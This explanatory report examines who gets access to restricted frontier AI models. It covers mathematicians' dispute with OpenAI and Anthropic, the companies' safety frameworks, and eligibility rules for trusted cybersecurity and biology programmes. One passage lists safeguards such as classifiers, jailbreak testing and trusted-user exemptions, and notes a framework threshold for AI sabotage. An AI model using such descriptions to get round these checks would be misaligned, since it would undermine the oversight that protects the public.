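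Campaigners have more time to win better rules than to win access to a particular model. The export controls on Fable lasted 18 days, too short for most lawsuits or bills to have any effect. The framework will also apply to later models, and publishing the criteria for trusted partners would at least let rejected applicants see which ones they didn't meet.

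## What have mathematicians gained by asking for access to unreleased models?

Mathematicians do not appear to have gained access to any unreleased model by asking for it. Since they began complaining in autumn 2026, OpenAI has published hundreds of results with some information about how its model produced them, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each committed $5 million to a research fund. Scientists can also get cheaper accounts for public models, but Anthropic announced its largest such offer before the dispute began.

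### The grievance

Some mathematicians anticipated the problem. In June 2026, an international group of researchers published the Leiden Declaration on AI and mathematics. IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* introduces the declaration with the question of what happens when a proof comes from a company's model that academics cannot use.

OpenAI gave mathematicians a real example to point to in September, when one of its internal models proved that a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Whether this can happen was a long-standing question and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million to whoever solves it. OpenAI began the work on 1 September after hearing a rumour that it later connected with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor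 at New York University, who had worked together for about a year. OpenAI's agents, copies of a model working as a team, found their proof in about 88 hours. Truthout's opinion piece *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations* puts the computing bill at $15–20 million.

OpenAI also announced in September that its model had solved more than 100 open problems, but did not say which ones, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Mathematicians therefore could not tell whether the problems they were working on were among them.

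OpenAI gave its unreleased model about 4,000 problems and, on 6 October, published 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reported that the manuscripts include solutions to, or significant progress on, hundreds of open problems.

Twenty-seven winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, signed a declaration called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". According to Truthout, they object to the companies' behaviour rather than the technology, because the companies use famous problems to show off their models and rush out results in a way that leaves mathematicians with less control over their own subject.

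### The advisory group's statements

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) has dealt with OpenAI most directly. It works under the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and its nine members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. OpenAI had approached some of them about setting up an external advisory board, but they and the company agreed to form an independent group instead. Its members are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions.

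AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, published on 29 September 2026, opens with a request that companies "stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models". According to The Indian Express, the group warned that such testing could create a two-tier system in which companies get ahead of everyone else and mathematicians become alienated from their own discipline.

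Companies could avoid a two-tier system either by stopping the tests or by letting everyone use the models. Capucci (2026), who liked the advice, understood it to mean that companies should preferably not do this work at all, and that they would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equitable access to their best models.

The request to stop is harder to defend. Anyone can use a correct proof once a company publishes it, and developers need difficult problems to find out what a new model can do. OpenAI also argues that AI could eventually give researchers new tools for making discoveries. AGMAI would presumably reply that mathematicians want to understand why a theorem is true, and that hundreds of proofs nobody has digested do little to help with that. This is a good reason to release results more carefully, but a weaker reason to stop looking for them.

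More than 600 people answered AGMAI's survey before it wrote its recommendations, and AGMAI says a clear plurality supported them. But the survey asked how companies should release results, so the replies don't measure how many mathematicians want access to the models.

AGMAI made another request in late October, which theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mathstodon, a social network popular with mathematicians. OpenAI had asked particular scientists to lead work on new results that it had not yet published, and AGMAI objected that "understanding should develop in the open, with everyone given the same access". OpenAI had said it was waiting for the proofs to be formalised, meaning rewritten so that the program Lean could check them. OpenAI had since said that this was complete, so AGMAI saw no scientific reason for further delay.

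The request probably concerned three results that OpenAI announced around that time. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yapay zeka modelleri matematik, bilgisayar bilimi ve fizikte üç bilimsel sonuca* reports that one of them disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about the minimum time computers need to solve certain problems. OpenAI planned to let independent reviewers examine its raw output and to pay for a conference on the consequences for computer science.

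### Access to results and access to models

The "same access" that AGMAI demanded in October was access to proofs. A company can grant this by posting files, which seldom gives anyone a dangerous tool. Access to a model is riskier because users can choose what problems it works on, and some may choose harmful ones. For instance, a model that can prove theorems might also find a way to break encryption.

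In *A Modest Proposal*, Peter Woit of Columbia University argues that OpenAI should document exactly how it got the Navier–Stokes result. Experimental scientists publish their methods partly so that others can repeat their experiments. Mathematicians can check a proof without repeating the search that found it, but Woit points out that publishing methods also lets others use them to get further results.

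Documentation would help only those who have a good enough model and can pay to run it. Navier–Stokes was prohibitively expensive because OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving that problem alone. The October results were much cheaper. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, the model worked mostly from a single prompt and used an average of about three hours' worth of computing per solution. The instructions were also simple. One line told the model that even if a problem was open, "the intention is that you should resolve it".

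This makes the case for access to the model stronger than it was in September. An ordinary account would have let a mathematician try many of the October problems, though not repeat the Navier–Stokes effort. For most of the October results, outsiders mainly lacked the model itself.

### The Royal Society meeting

About a month after the October release, leading British mathematicians, including three Fields medallists, met at the Royal Society in London. Infobae, citing The Observer, reports that the mathematicians feared OpenAI and Anthropic would control access to their models' mathematical advances and put those advances behind paywalls.

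Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, accepted that companies have some legitimate secrets, such as a technique for breaking the encryption that protects online commerce. But he strongly objected to private ownership of fundamental knowledge, and asked why the companies should decide who gets to use these tools, and on what basis. He compared the companies with CERN, the European physics laboratory, where a research board advised by scientific committees decides who may use the Large Hadron Collider.

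The comparison with CERN is more useful for deciding who gets access than for deciding what they can use. Governments fund CERN, so they can set the rules for using it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic own their models. A board of mathematicians could allocate whatever time the companies agreed to give, but it could not make them offer an unreleased model.

Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, had told The Observer about a related problem a month earlier. Anthropic pays mathematicians to formalise and write up solutions that its models have found, so the company chooses who writes the paper. Outsiders may see the work early, but only if Anthropic picks them.

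Hairer told the paper that open models are no substitute because they cannot compete with the best closed ones. He worried that two American companies would control one of the main tools of mathematical research. The meeting ended without a joint statement or a date for talks with the companies.

### The Simons fund

On 15 October, the Simons Foundation (2026), a large private funder of mathematics, announced a $15 million effort to help mathematicians examine AI-assisted results and learn to use the tools. OpenAI and Anthropic each committed $5 million, and the rest presumably comes from the foundation. The money will pay for workshops, conferences and other work.

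The foundation manages and awards the money, partly through an open call for proposals. This is close to AGMAI's recommendation two weeks earlier that existing non-profit institutions, rather than AI companies or AGMAI itself, should choose what to support. It also partly answers Bridson's question, since the companies do not pick the recipients, though they still decide which models to offer.

Judging by their announcements, the companies have promised only public models. NDTV's *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore* reproduces both statements. Anthropic's $5 million consists of "funding, compute, and Claude access". OpenAI promised researchers supported by the foundation "access to our models and computing resources" as well as money. Neither company mentioned unreleased models. OpenAI's wording is broad enough to include one, but if it meant to share the model behind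 the October results, it would probably have said so, given how many people were asking for it.

The access is also for grant holders, not for any mathematician who applies to OpenAI or Anthropic. On 19 October the Simons Foundation invited applications for its *Targeted Grants to Math+AI Institutes* (2026), due by 1 December. This may be the promised open call or part of it, though the foundation has other grants for institutes. Ana Caraiani, a professor at Imperial College London, objected that no institution in Romania, where she was born, can apply to use the models, and that the same is true of most countries. Her objection is serious because the fund was meant to help the mathematical community as a whole. Well-funded departments in eligible countries are also more likely to be able to pay for AI already.

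The fund is small compared with the companies' own spending. If Truthout's estimate is right, the computing OpenAI used on Navier–Stokes was worth at least as much as the whole fund. Grants of this size can help people understand what the companies have done, but they won't let many mathematicians compete with the companies.

### Anthropic's seats for scientists

Anthropic has a separate offer with much wider eligibility. *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026), published on 27 August, announced 10,000 one-year Claude subscriptions for scientists. Standard seats are free, and premium seats, which have five times the usage limit, cost $15 a month. According to Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists*, scientists at academic and non-profit research institutions worldwide are eligible, so Romanian mathematicians should be able to apply.

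The autumn protests can't have caused this offer, because Anthropic made it before OpenAI began work on Navier–Stokes. Anthropic's free credits for research projects began earlier still, in May 2025. On 28 October its *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) named 20 partners in an expansion of the credits programme. The timing makes a link to the dispute more plausible here, but Anthropic said it had been working with such partners over the past year, and its August announcement had already promised credits for more fields of science.

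Cheap seats still matter to people who cannot afford the public models. In Proofs and Prompts' *What AI can do for math* (2026), Alice Barbora Tumpach, a senior researcher working in Austria, discloses that she has no professional AI account. She thinks mathematicians should state in every paper what resources they had. Hers is only one case, and she may be eligible for a free seat, but it shows that a mathematician can have less access to AI than others do without wanting anything unreleased.

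### The mathematicians who want to stop cooperating

The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), an American professional group, does not want mathematicians to bargain for better access. On 7 October, AHM (2026) responded to OpenAI's release by saying that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done" and urging them to stop working with the company. It called the publication of over 700 files at once a demonstration of power rather than scholarship. The Indian Express reports that the association has 752 members, who pledge not to work with commercial AI companies or publish AI-generated mathematical writing.

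Its statement also accuses OpenAI of using AGMAI for legitimacy while ignoring the group's main request. The accusation has some merit, because OpenAI said that AGMAI's recommendations had informed the release, although AGMAI had asked it not to test its models on such problems. AGMAI stressed that taking part was not an endorsement of the results, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*. Still, an advisory group that talks to a company can win small improvements that a boycott cannot, though it also makes the company look more responsible.

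Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but OpenAI and Anthropic still want experts to explain the proofs and find uses for them. Mathematicians could withhold that help, but a boycott would have to be much larger to deprive the companies of it. Three weeks after the association's appeal, OpenAI had lined up scientists to lead work on its next results.

The association has sympathisers beyond its membership. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports that Tao shared the association's statement. Caraiani is a member, which is consistent with her complaint about Romania because people can object to an unfair system of access without wanting to use it.

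### What changed and what the companies refused

AGMAI's September recommendations make it possible to compare what mathematicians asked for with what OpenAI did:

| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Said it would continue |
| Publish significant results as soon as possible | Published 722 manuscripts a week later |
| Name the model | Did not |
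| Publish the prompts | Did not publish them with the results |
| Summarise the model's reasoning | Did so for 10 selected problems |
| Give the time and cost of computing | Gave estimates |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Gave statistics on the problems it had tried |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Formalised many, and promised more |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Used GitHub, with rules for revisions and citations |
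| Pay for work on understanding the results | Committed $5 million through the Simons Foundation |

OpenAI probably intended to publish the results anyway, since it had approached the mathematicians itself and AGMAI's first task was to advise it on coordinating the release. The pressure more likely affected what OpenAI disclosed alongside the proofs. In September it had announced more than 100 solutions without naming any, and after the criticism it gave figures for its attempts and computing. The money is harder to attribute to the pressure. It came 16 days after AGMAI's advice, but a partnership between two rival companies and a foundation may well have taken longer to arrange.

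Biologists cited *Nature*'s policy on code against DeepMind over AlphaFold 3, but mathematicians had no such rule to enforce because OpenAI published on GitHub rather than in a journal. OpenAI could therefore accept only the recommendations that suited it. Publishing proofs brought it attention, and paying for workshops cost little compared with its computing. Stopping the tests would have meant giving up a very public way to show what its models can do, and sharing the model would have meant releasing it before the company was ready.

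OpenAI may still release the model. Mathematicians would then get it on the same terms as other customers, and those without a grant or discount would have to pay. By then, OpenAI may be working on the next problems with a stronger model, since it plans to keep testing its most advanced models on mathematics.

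## What criteria decide who gets access?

Anthropic and OpenAI publish rules on who may use their restricted models for security research and biology, so researchers in those fields can often apply for access. Mathematicians who wanted OpenAI's unreleased model had nowhere to apply. The published rules favour organisations over people who work alone, and they leave the companies a lot of discretion. They apply only once a developer has decided, mainly under its safety framework, not to give everyone the full model.

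### Whether to release a model

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's safety framework for catastrophic risks. It calls for stronger protections when a model could do any of these things:

- significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons
- replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind
- carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely, in places where people rely heavily on AI
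- automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, especially in AI itself

None of these thresholds covers hacking, which helps explain why Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview did not come from its framework. For the weapons thresholds, Anthropic's protections include classifiers, constant testing for jailbreaks, and access controls that exempt trusted users from the classifiers. Vetting users makes a general release easier, because the company can block a dangerous ability for the public and still let trusted users have it.

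Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pausing development and release if it could not put the required protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The new version lists the protections Anthropic plans to have whatever its rivals do, and separately recommends stricter ones for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. Every three to six months, the company publishes a report on whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and a designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, make the final decision. The change fits Anthropic's reluctance to pause alone, but it removes a clear test that people who want tighter limits could hold the company to.

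Rivals' capabilities can make Anthropic more or less willing to release a model. If it had a model that could automate AI research, and clear evidence that nobody else would soon have one, it would delay the model until it could argue strongly that the catastrophic risks were contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks, its board and a separate oversight trust must also approve the decision.

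OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Before releasing such a model, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. At the Critical level, it needs safeguards during development too. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The Decoder reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, as long as overall risk does not rise.

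In August 2026 OpenAI had to decide what to do about Astra, a model it was preparing for release. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in the model. OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified good enough safeguards. OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and monitored the rest. It later released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI may have thought that the stricter controls were good enough for a Critical model, or that an unconfirmed result did not trigger the rule. It did not explain which, so outsiders could not tell whether it had followed its framework.

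Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also ties protections to levels of capability. Before general release, staff must write a safety case arguing that they have reduced severe risks to an acceptable level, and an internal governance body must approve it, according to ConductAtlas. The company also acknowledges that its security measures will be fully effective only if the rest of the industry adopts them. In September 2025, Google began requiring safety case reviews for large internal rollouts of some models too, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported.

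Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI makes public demand a condition for release. Under their rules, a rival's release of a similar model is a better argument for release than a long petition. Evidence of useful work could also support the case for release when Anthropic weighs risks against benefits.

### How Anthropic chose Glasswing's partners

Until October 2026, Anthropic gave access to Mythos mainly by accepting organisations into Project Glasswing. When it expanded the project in June, Anthropic said that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. In later expansions, it planned to prioritise essential infrastructure, maintainers of critical open-source software, and safety testers.

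This test depends on how many people rely on an applicant's software, not on how badly the applicant wants the model or how many people support the request. A volunteer who maintains a small piece of code inside most of the world's servers might pass, while a regional hospital group that hackers attack every week would fall far short of 100 million. This is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, because repairing widely used software protects everyone who depends on it, including the hospitals. But Anthropic made the estimates itself, and outsiders could not check them without the new partners' names. The figure also applied only to "most partners", so some got in without reaching it.

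### Anthropic's three tiers

In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced plans to expand the Cyber Verification Program, which then loosened the safeguards only on less capable models. On 6 October, Anthropic added Mythos and divided the programme into tiers. The rules below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), as they stood at the start of December.

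| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals on a paid plan | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Typical work | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Attacking critical systems such as power grids, with permission |
| Number of users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
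| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

All three tiers include Mythos 5.2. They loosen only the cybersecurity safeguards, so a security researcher with Defense Access still faces the same biology blocks as everyone else. Anthropic forbids uses such as extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data in every tier. It also warns that approved users may still find some permitted work blocked.

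Much of the programme aims to stop people from stealing an approved user's access. Defense Access requires multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), and users must replace their API keys (the codes that let programs use the model) at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026 the second proof must be a kind that a fake website cannot capture, and long-lived keys will no longer work. Organisations that want Red Team Access must also confirm that they control their staff's devices, limit outgoing network connections and carry out background checks.

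Members must let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. However, organisations that already have a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos can use the programme with no retention for their internal work. Anthropic is also preparing a system that will let eligible organisations store the data in their own cloud. These arrangements are for organisations, although an individual researcher who investigates attacks on journalists, for example, might have a better reason for secrecy than many companies do.

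Red Team Access has the most detailed requirements. A penetration testing firm can qualify with one item from a list, such as a recognised testing accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE catalogue, the public register of known software flaws. The item must be in the firm's own name. A smaller firm with none of these needs all of the following:

- business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
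- at least two testers with recognised qualifications in attacking systems
- a recent contract, report or client reference

Meeting the requirements does not guarantee approval. Anthropic prefers evidence that it can check independently, and a LinkedIn profile is usually not enough.

Specialized Access is narrower still. Applicants must show that they have permission to test systems that large parts of society depend on, and describe work that they cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government. Operating critical infrastructure, such as a power station, is not enough to qualify, since Anthropic thinks Defense Access suits most operators. For current models, however, Glasswing's members move to Specialized Access without a new review, according to the October version of *Cyber Verification Program*. A water company that joined Glasswing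 in June may therefore have more access than a similar company that applied in October.

That version also said Anthropic might refuse an organisation because its main business is not defensive or because Anthropic cannot confirm who it is. Anthropic also considers the laws where the organisation operates, including the risk that someone could force the organisation to hand over access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. The December version omits this list, so a rejected organisation has less information about why it was refused, unless the refusal itself explains more. The organisation can reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence, but Anthropic does not describe any appeal to a different reviewer. Anthropic can also withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its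 policies.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's programme now has two levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Adults can apply for Blue as individuals, but only organisations can apply for Red. Blue gives individuals less than Anthropic's Defense Access does. It loosens cybersecurity safeguards on some models, including GPT-6 Sol, but not on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest general model. Red also loosens them on GPT-6.2 Astra and adds access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised security model. A newer security model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval.

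An individual needs a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. A passkey saved on a phone does not count. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that identity verification includes a government document and "know your customer" checks like those banks make. People in some regions cannot apply. Approval does not change how long OpenAI keeps a customer's data.

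OpenAI says it considers identity and trust, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last factor is vague and probably helps people who already work on widely used systems. Members may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. In June, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* gave penetration testing, taking malware apart and cryptographic research as examples of permitted work. OpenAI bans members from passing access on to customers, and says buying a product or signing a contract does not guarantee approval.

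Refused applicants have little recourse. They can sometimes repeat the identity check, but OpenAI says its support staff cannot override a decision or explain the checks behind it. One security researcher reported in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success* that they had passed OpenAI's document check but still got a message that the account was ineligible or the identity unverified. Anthropic had approved the same person for its own programme immediately. OpenAI's support staff said they could not escalate the case. Alenezi, a certified bug bounty hunter (someone companies pay for reporting flaws), described in *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC* an identity check that kept failing and restarting.

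Two forum posts are too few to show how often this happens, but OpenAI has admitted to a wider error. It removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue because of a technical problem in its verification process. It apologised and told them to apply again, but it did not promise to restore their access, and it judged the new applications by its current requirements. Someone could therefore lose access through no fault of their own and then be refused under stricter requirements.

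### GPT-Rosalind

GPT-Rosalind is OpenAI's family of models for biology and drug research. It has no application route for individuals. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two main ways in:

- Organisations can apply if they have one of OpenAI's business agreements. A verified employee applies, and an owner or administrator accepts the terms and prices.
- Laboratories at American universities can apply through an academic plan. The head of the laboratory or a designated lead makes the application.

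OpenAI places approved organisations in one of two tiers. The Discovery tier provides an older model, with stricter monitoring, for everyday work such as reviewing papers, analysing data and planning experiments. The Research tier adds GPT-6 Rosalind Research, but so far only for a limited set of organisations. In both tiers, only authorised staff may use the model, and only for internal work. They may not share their logins or build a public service on the model.

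OpenAI's application form, *Request access*, sets out three principles. The organisation must do legitimate research "with clear public benefit", such as advancing medicine or improving public health. It must have ways to report misconduct and prevent misuse by insiders, and must name somebody accountable for safety. It must also give access only to people with an approved need. The person who submits the form has to pass a government ID check. These requirements make sense for a model that might help somebody design a pathogen, since a large laboratory already has biosafety staff and can discipline an employee who misuses the tool. A small charity may be just as trustworthy but find it harder to prove.

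Other OpenAI programmes also focus on organisations. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers the company's ordinary models and is for vetted organisations. The *Rosalind Biodefense Program* pays for researchers, public health teams and charitable organisations to use GPT-Rosalind in work such as disease surveillance.

OpenAI tells refused applicants to follow the instructions in their decision notice and to contact support if the next step is unclear. They can reapply, but OpenAI does not mention an independent appeal.

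The Digital Rights Foundation responded to the launch of GPT-Rosalind by raising concerns about researchers outside Western institutions. The academic plan is narrower than those concerns suggest, because it excludes universities in Canada and Germany as well as Pakistan. Laboratories there need a business agreement with OpenAI, which costs money and may require a signature that a single research group has no authority to give. The Simons fund for mathematicians drew a similar complaint about which countries' institutions could apply.

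### Three applicants

Three honest people might each have a good reason to ask for access to a restricted model: an independent security researcher who analyses malware and looks for flaws in open-source software, a freelance penetration tester whom companies pay to break into their systems, and a patient with a rare disease who wants to use a biology model to look for treatments.

| Applicant | Anthropic | OpenAI |
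|---|---|---|
| Independent researcher | Can get Defense Access | Can get Daybreak Blue |
| Freelance tester applying as an individual | Can get Defense Access, which does not cover penetration testing | Can get Daybreak Blue, but not apply for Red |
| Freelance tester with a one-person company | Can apply for Red Team Access, then for permission to serve clients | Can apply for Daybreak Red, but not use it for customers |
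| Patient | No route through the Cyber Verification Program | No route to GPT-Rosalind |

Anthropic's criteria suit independent researchers, who should need only a passport, perhaps a selfie, a description of their work and a secure login, and should get a decision in about two days. On Pro, Anthropic's cheapest eligible plan, they have to buy extra credits to use Mythos. They can search for flaws in return for bounties as long as they work independently and not for a client. But writing exploits requires Red Team Access, so they may be able to confirm that a flaw exists but not build the full attack that would show how serious it is. OpenAI requires a security key and loosens safeguards for them only on weaker models.

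The freelance tester works alone and cannot apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access as an individual. A registered company can apply, but without accreditation or similar proof it needs two qualified testers, and the freelancer's company has only its owner. A CVE credit in the company's name would remove the need for a second tester. A credit in the tester's own name might not, because Anthropic wants the name on the evidence to match the applicant. The company would then need separate approval to work for clients, who could see only the finished report. The clients cannot easily help, since Anthropic tells organisations that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply.

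OpenAI's rules are less clear about whether a freelance penetration tester could use Daybreak. They allow members to test somebody else's system with explicit permission, which every competent penetration tester gets. But they also bar members from using Daybreak for their customers, and a freelancer's work is nearly always for a customer. OpenAI directs people with such work to a separate partner programme. It may intend only to stop firms from reselling access, in which case the freelancer could use Daybreak.

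The patient has nothing to apply for as an individual. Anthropic's cybersecurity tiers would not loosen its biology safeguards, and its biology programme is for life scientists. GPT-Rosalind is for organisations and laboratories. Buying a subscription does not help. The patient could ask a scientist at an approved institution to take on the case. The scientist could then use the model if the institution treated the work as part of its own research, but could not lend the patient a login. The patient could also found a research charity, but few seriously ill people could do so in time, because the charity would need a business agreement and formal safety oversight, and would have to show a public benefit beyond one person's treatment.

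The patient can get Rosalind Workbench, OpenAI's set of tools for viewing and analysing biological data, without approval. Together with a generally available model, it might help with reading papers or organising test results. Whether GPT-Rosalind would add much for this patient depends on the disease and on who interprets the answers.

### How much discretion the companies keep

Anthropic's cybersecurity rules are the most specific. An organisation can see from them which documents it lacks, how many people it may add and roughly how long a decision should take. OpenAI publishes its technical requirements in similar detail, but gives only broad factors for deciding who gets access. For GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI also has to judge whether research has a clear public benefit, and reasonable reviewers could disagree about that.

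Some vagueness is justified. If a company published exactly how it detects false identities, criminals could prepare for the checks. The risk of being compelled to hand over access is also hard to reduce to a rule, because laws and governments change. But these reasons don't justify much secrecy about ordinary requirements. If a company tells applicants that they were rejected because their business registration was too recent, honest applicants can act on that information and attackers gain little from it.

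The US government's role in Specialized Access is even less transparent. Anthropic says it reviews applications with the government, but does not explain what happens if the two disagree. This matters especially to foreign applicants, because two American institutions will judge whether they can be trusted with a tool for testing their own countries' infrastructure.

The written rules favour American universities, organisations with registration papers, security staff and a contract, and Glasswing's early members, who keep their place without a new review. They are hardest on people outside institutions, such as freelancers and patients, and on applicants in countries that a company does not serve or trust. Much of this is because a company can check an organisation more easily than a stranger, and an organisation has more to lose from misuse. Those differences are a reason to ask individuals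 for more evidence, but they don't explain why some programmes have no route for them at all.

Under the written rules, none of these programmes counts fame or petitions. Professional reputation does count, since Anthropic accepts conference talks and published research as evidence for some teams. A researcher well known to other specialists therefore has an advantage over an equally skilled but lesser-known one.

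OpenAI also says that some individuals may have Daybreak Red as an exception, although individuals cannot apply for it. It does not explain how it chooses them. They may be former partners or researchers whom its staff already trust. If publicity ever helps one person get a restricted model, it will more likely be through an exception like this than through the application form.

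## How does pressure change a company's decision?

Outsiders can change a company's decision by threatening something it needs, such as income, reputation, staff, expert help, its lead over rivals or freedom from government orders. Research on ordinary companies suggests that bad publicity works better than lost sales. AI developers have sometimes yielded to bad publicity within days, but mostly when they had to give up little.

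### Lost subscriptions

Cancelling subscriptions is the fastest way for users to put pressure on a company. A subscriber can cancel in minutes, and the company can see the cancellations the same day. This may help explain why OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August 2025 only for paying users.

The lost revenue can be small, though. If all of the roughly 24,000 people who signed the main GPT-4o petition had been paying $20 a month and had cancelled, OpenAI would have lost about $5.7 million a year. That is well below Truthout's estimate of what OpenAI spent on computing for the Navier–Stokes proof alone. A developer that is short of computing capacity loses even less, because it can use the freed capacity to serve other customers. OpenAI had more to fear from the complaints of August 2025, which also came from ordinary customers, than from the campaign of February 2026.

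### Damaged reputation

Brayden King, a professor of management at Northwestern University, studied why boycotts work if they seldom change what people buy. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), he examined boycotts that major American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott got a lot of media attention, and this effect was stronger at companies whose reputation had already declined.

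King (2011), in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, studied the same period again, using 133 boycotts of 189 corporate targets, 177 of which had usable data. The study distinguishes market disruption, which makes it harder for a company to earn or raise money, from mediated disruption, which damages its image through third parties such as newspapers. King measured the first by share prices and the second by counting articles. In the two days after activists announced a boycott, the target's shares were on average about half a percent lower than the wider market would have predicted. The Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011), a summary from King's own university, adds that shares fell by 0.7% for each day of national coverage, and that about 25% of the boycotts won a concession.

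Share prices varied so much (the standard deviation was 3.6 percentage points) that a half-percent change would be undetectable at any single company. A boycott also entered the sample only if at least one of five national newspapers had covered it, so the 25% excludes the many that got no such coverage. And coverage may not be what persuades managers, because a strong case from activists may convince journalists and managers separately.

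However, a boycott didn't need heavy news coverage. The average target got less than one further article in the next six months, and none got more than six. Companies near the top of *Fortune* magazine's list of admired firms attracted 4.4 times as much coverage as companies not on the list, and King advises such companies to concede early. Large, formal organisations got more coverage than informal groups. Demonstrations and celebrity supporters also increased coverage but had no effect on share prices.

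King was building on a 2007 study that he wrote with the sociologist Sarah Soule. It covered 342 protests against listed companies, all reported in the *New York Times* between 1962 and 1990. Shares fell by about 1% more than expected over the 26 days around a protest, or by 0.4% when King and Soule left out protests that coincided with other big company news. Falls were larger when the article was longer or the protest was about the treatment of workers or consumers. Neither the number of protesters nor an accompanying boycott made a statistically significant difference. Companies that had been in the news a lot before the protest lost less, perhaps because investors already knew about their problems.

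Later work is less encouraging for activists. In Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?*, from 2017, King still called media attention the best predictor of success, ahead of the number of people who sign a petition. But boycotts had become so common that King thought companies might do better to "wait it out". The Tippie College of Business' *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave* describes research by Danye Wang, who tracked store visits and card payments at more than 500 firms from 2018 to 2020. Consumer campaigns rarely succeeded, and Wang's results suggest that shareholders, suppliers and regulators may have much more power over a company. Wang and King agree that most shoppers keep shopping as before, but agree less on whether publicity can work anyway.

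### How far the research applies to AI developers

Two of the clearest AI cases fit King's account. The biologists who wanted the AlphaFold 3 code weren't paying for the model, so they couldn't withhold purchases, but they could embarrass DeepMind and *Nature*. Anthropic stopped hiding its limit on AI research a day after Fable's launch, far too soon to have lost much revenue. Anthropic also had an unusually strong reputation for safety to protect, and King found that admired companies attract the most coverage.

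Most of the boycotts in King's data aimed to stop something a company was doing. Religious grievances were the most common (23%), followed by racial discrimination (13%) and the environment (11%). Complaints about consumer products made up only 9%. In 2001, for instance, Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota over an advertisement that it considered racist. Toyota withdrew the advertisement and promised to spend more with minority-owned businesses. People who want access to a restricted model are asking for more of a company's product, so a boycott doesn't suit their aim well.

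Toyota's concession also posed no risk to public safety. A developer that released a model with strong hacking abilities to end a week of bad headlines could face much worse ones if criminals used it. A 25% concession rate would therefore be a misleading forecast for campaigns for access to restricted models. The research is a better guide to whether developers will give more notice, disclose more or bring back an old model.

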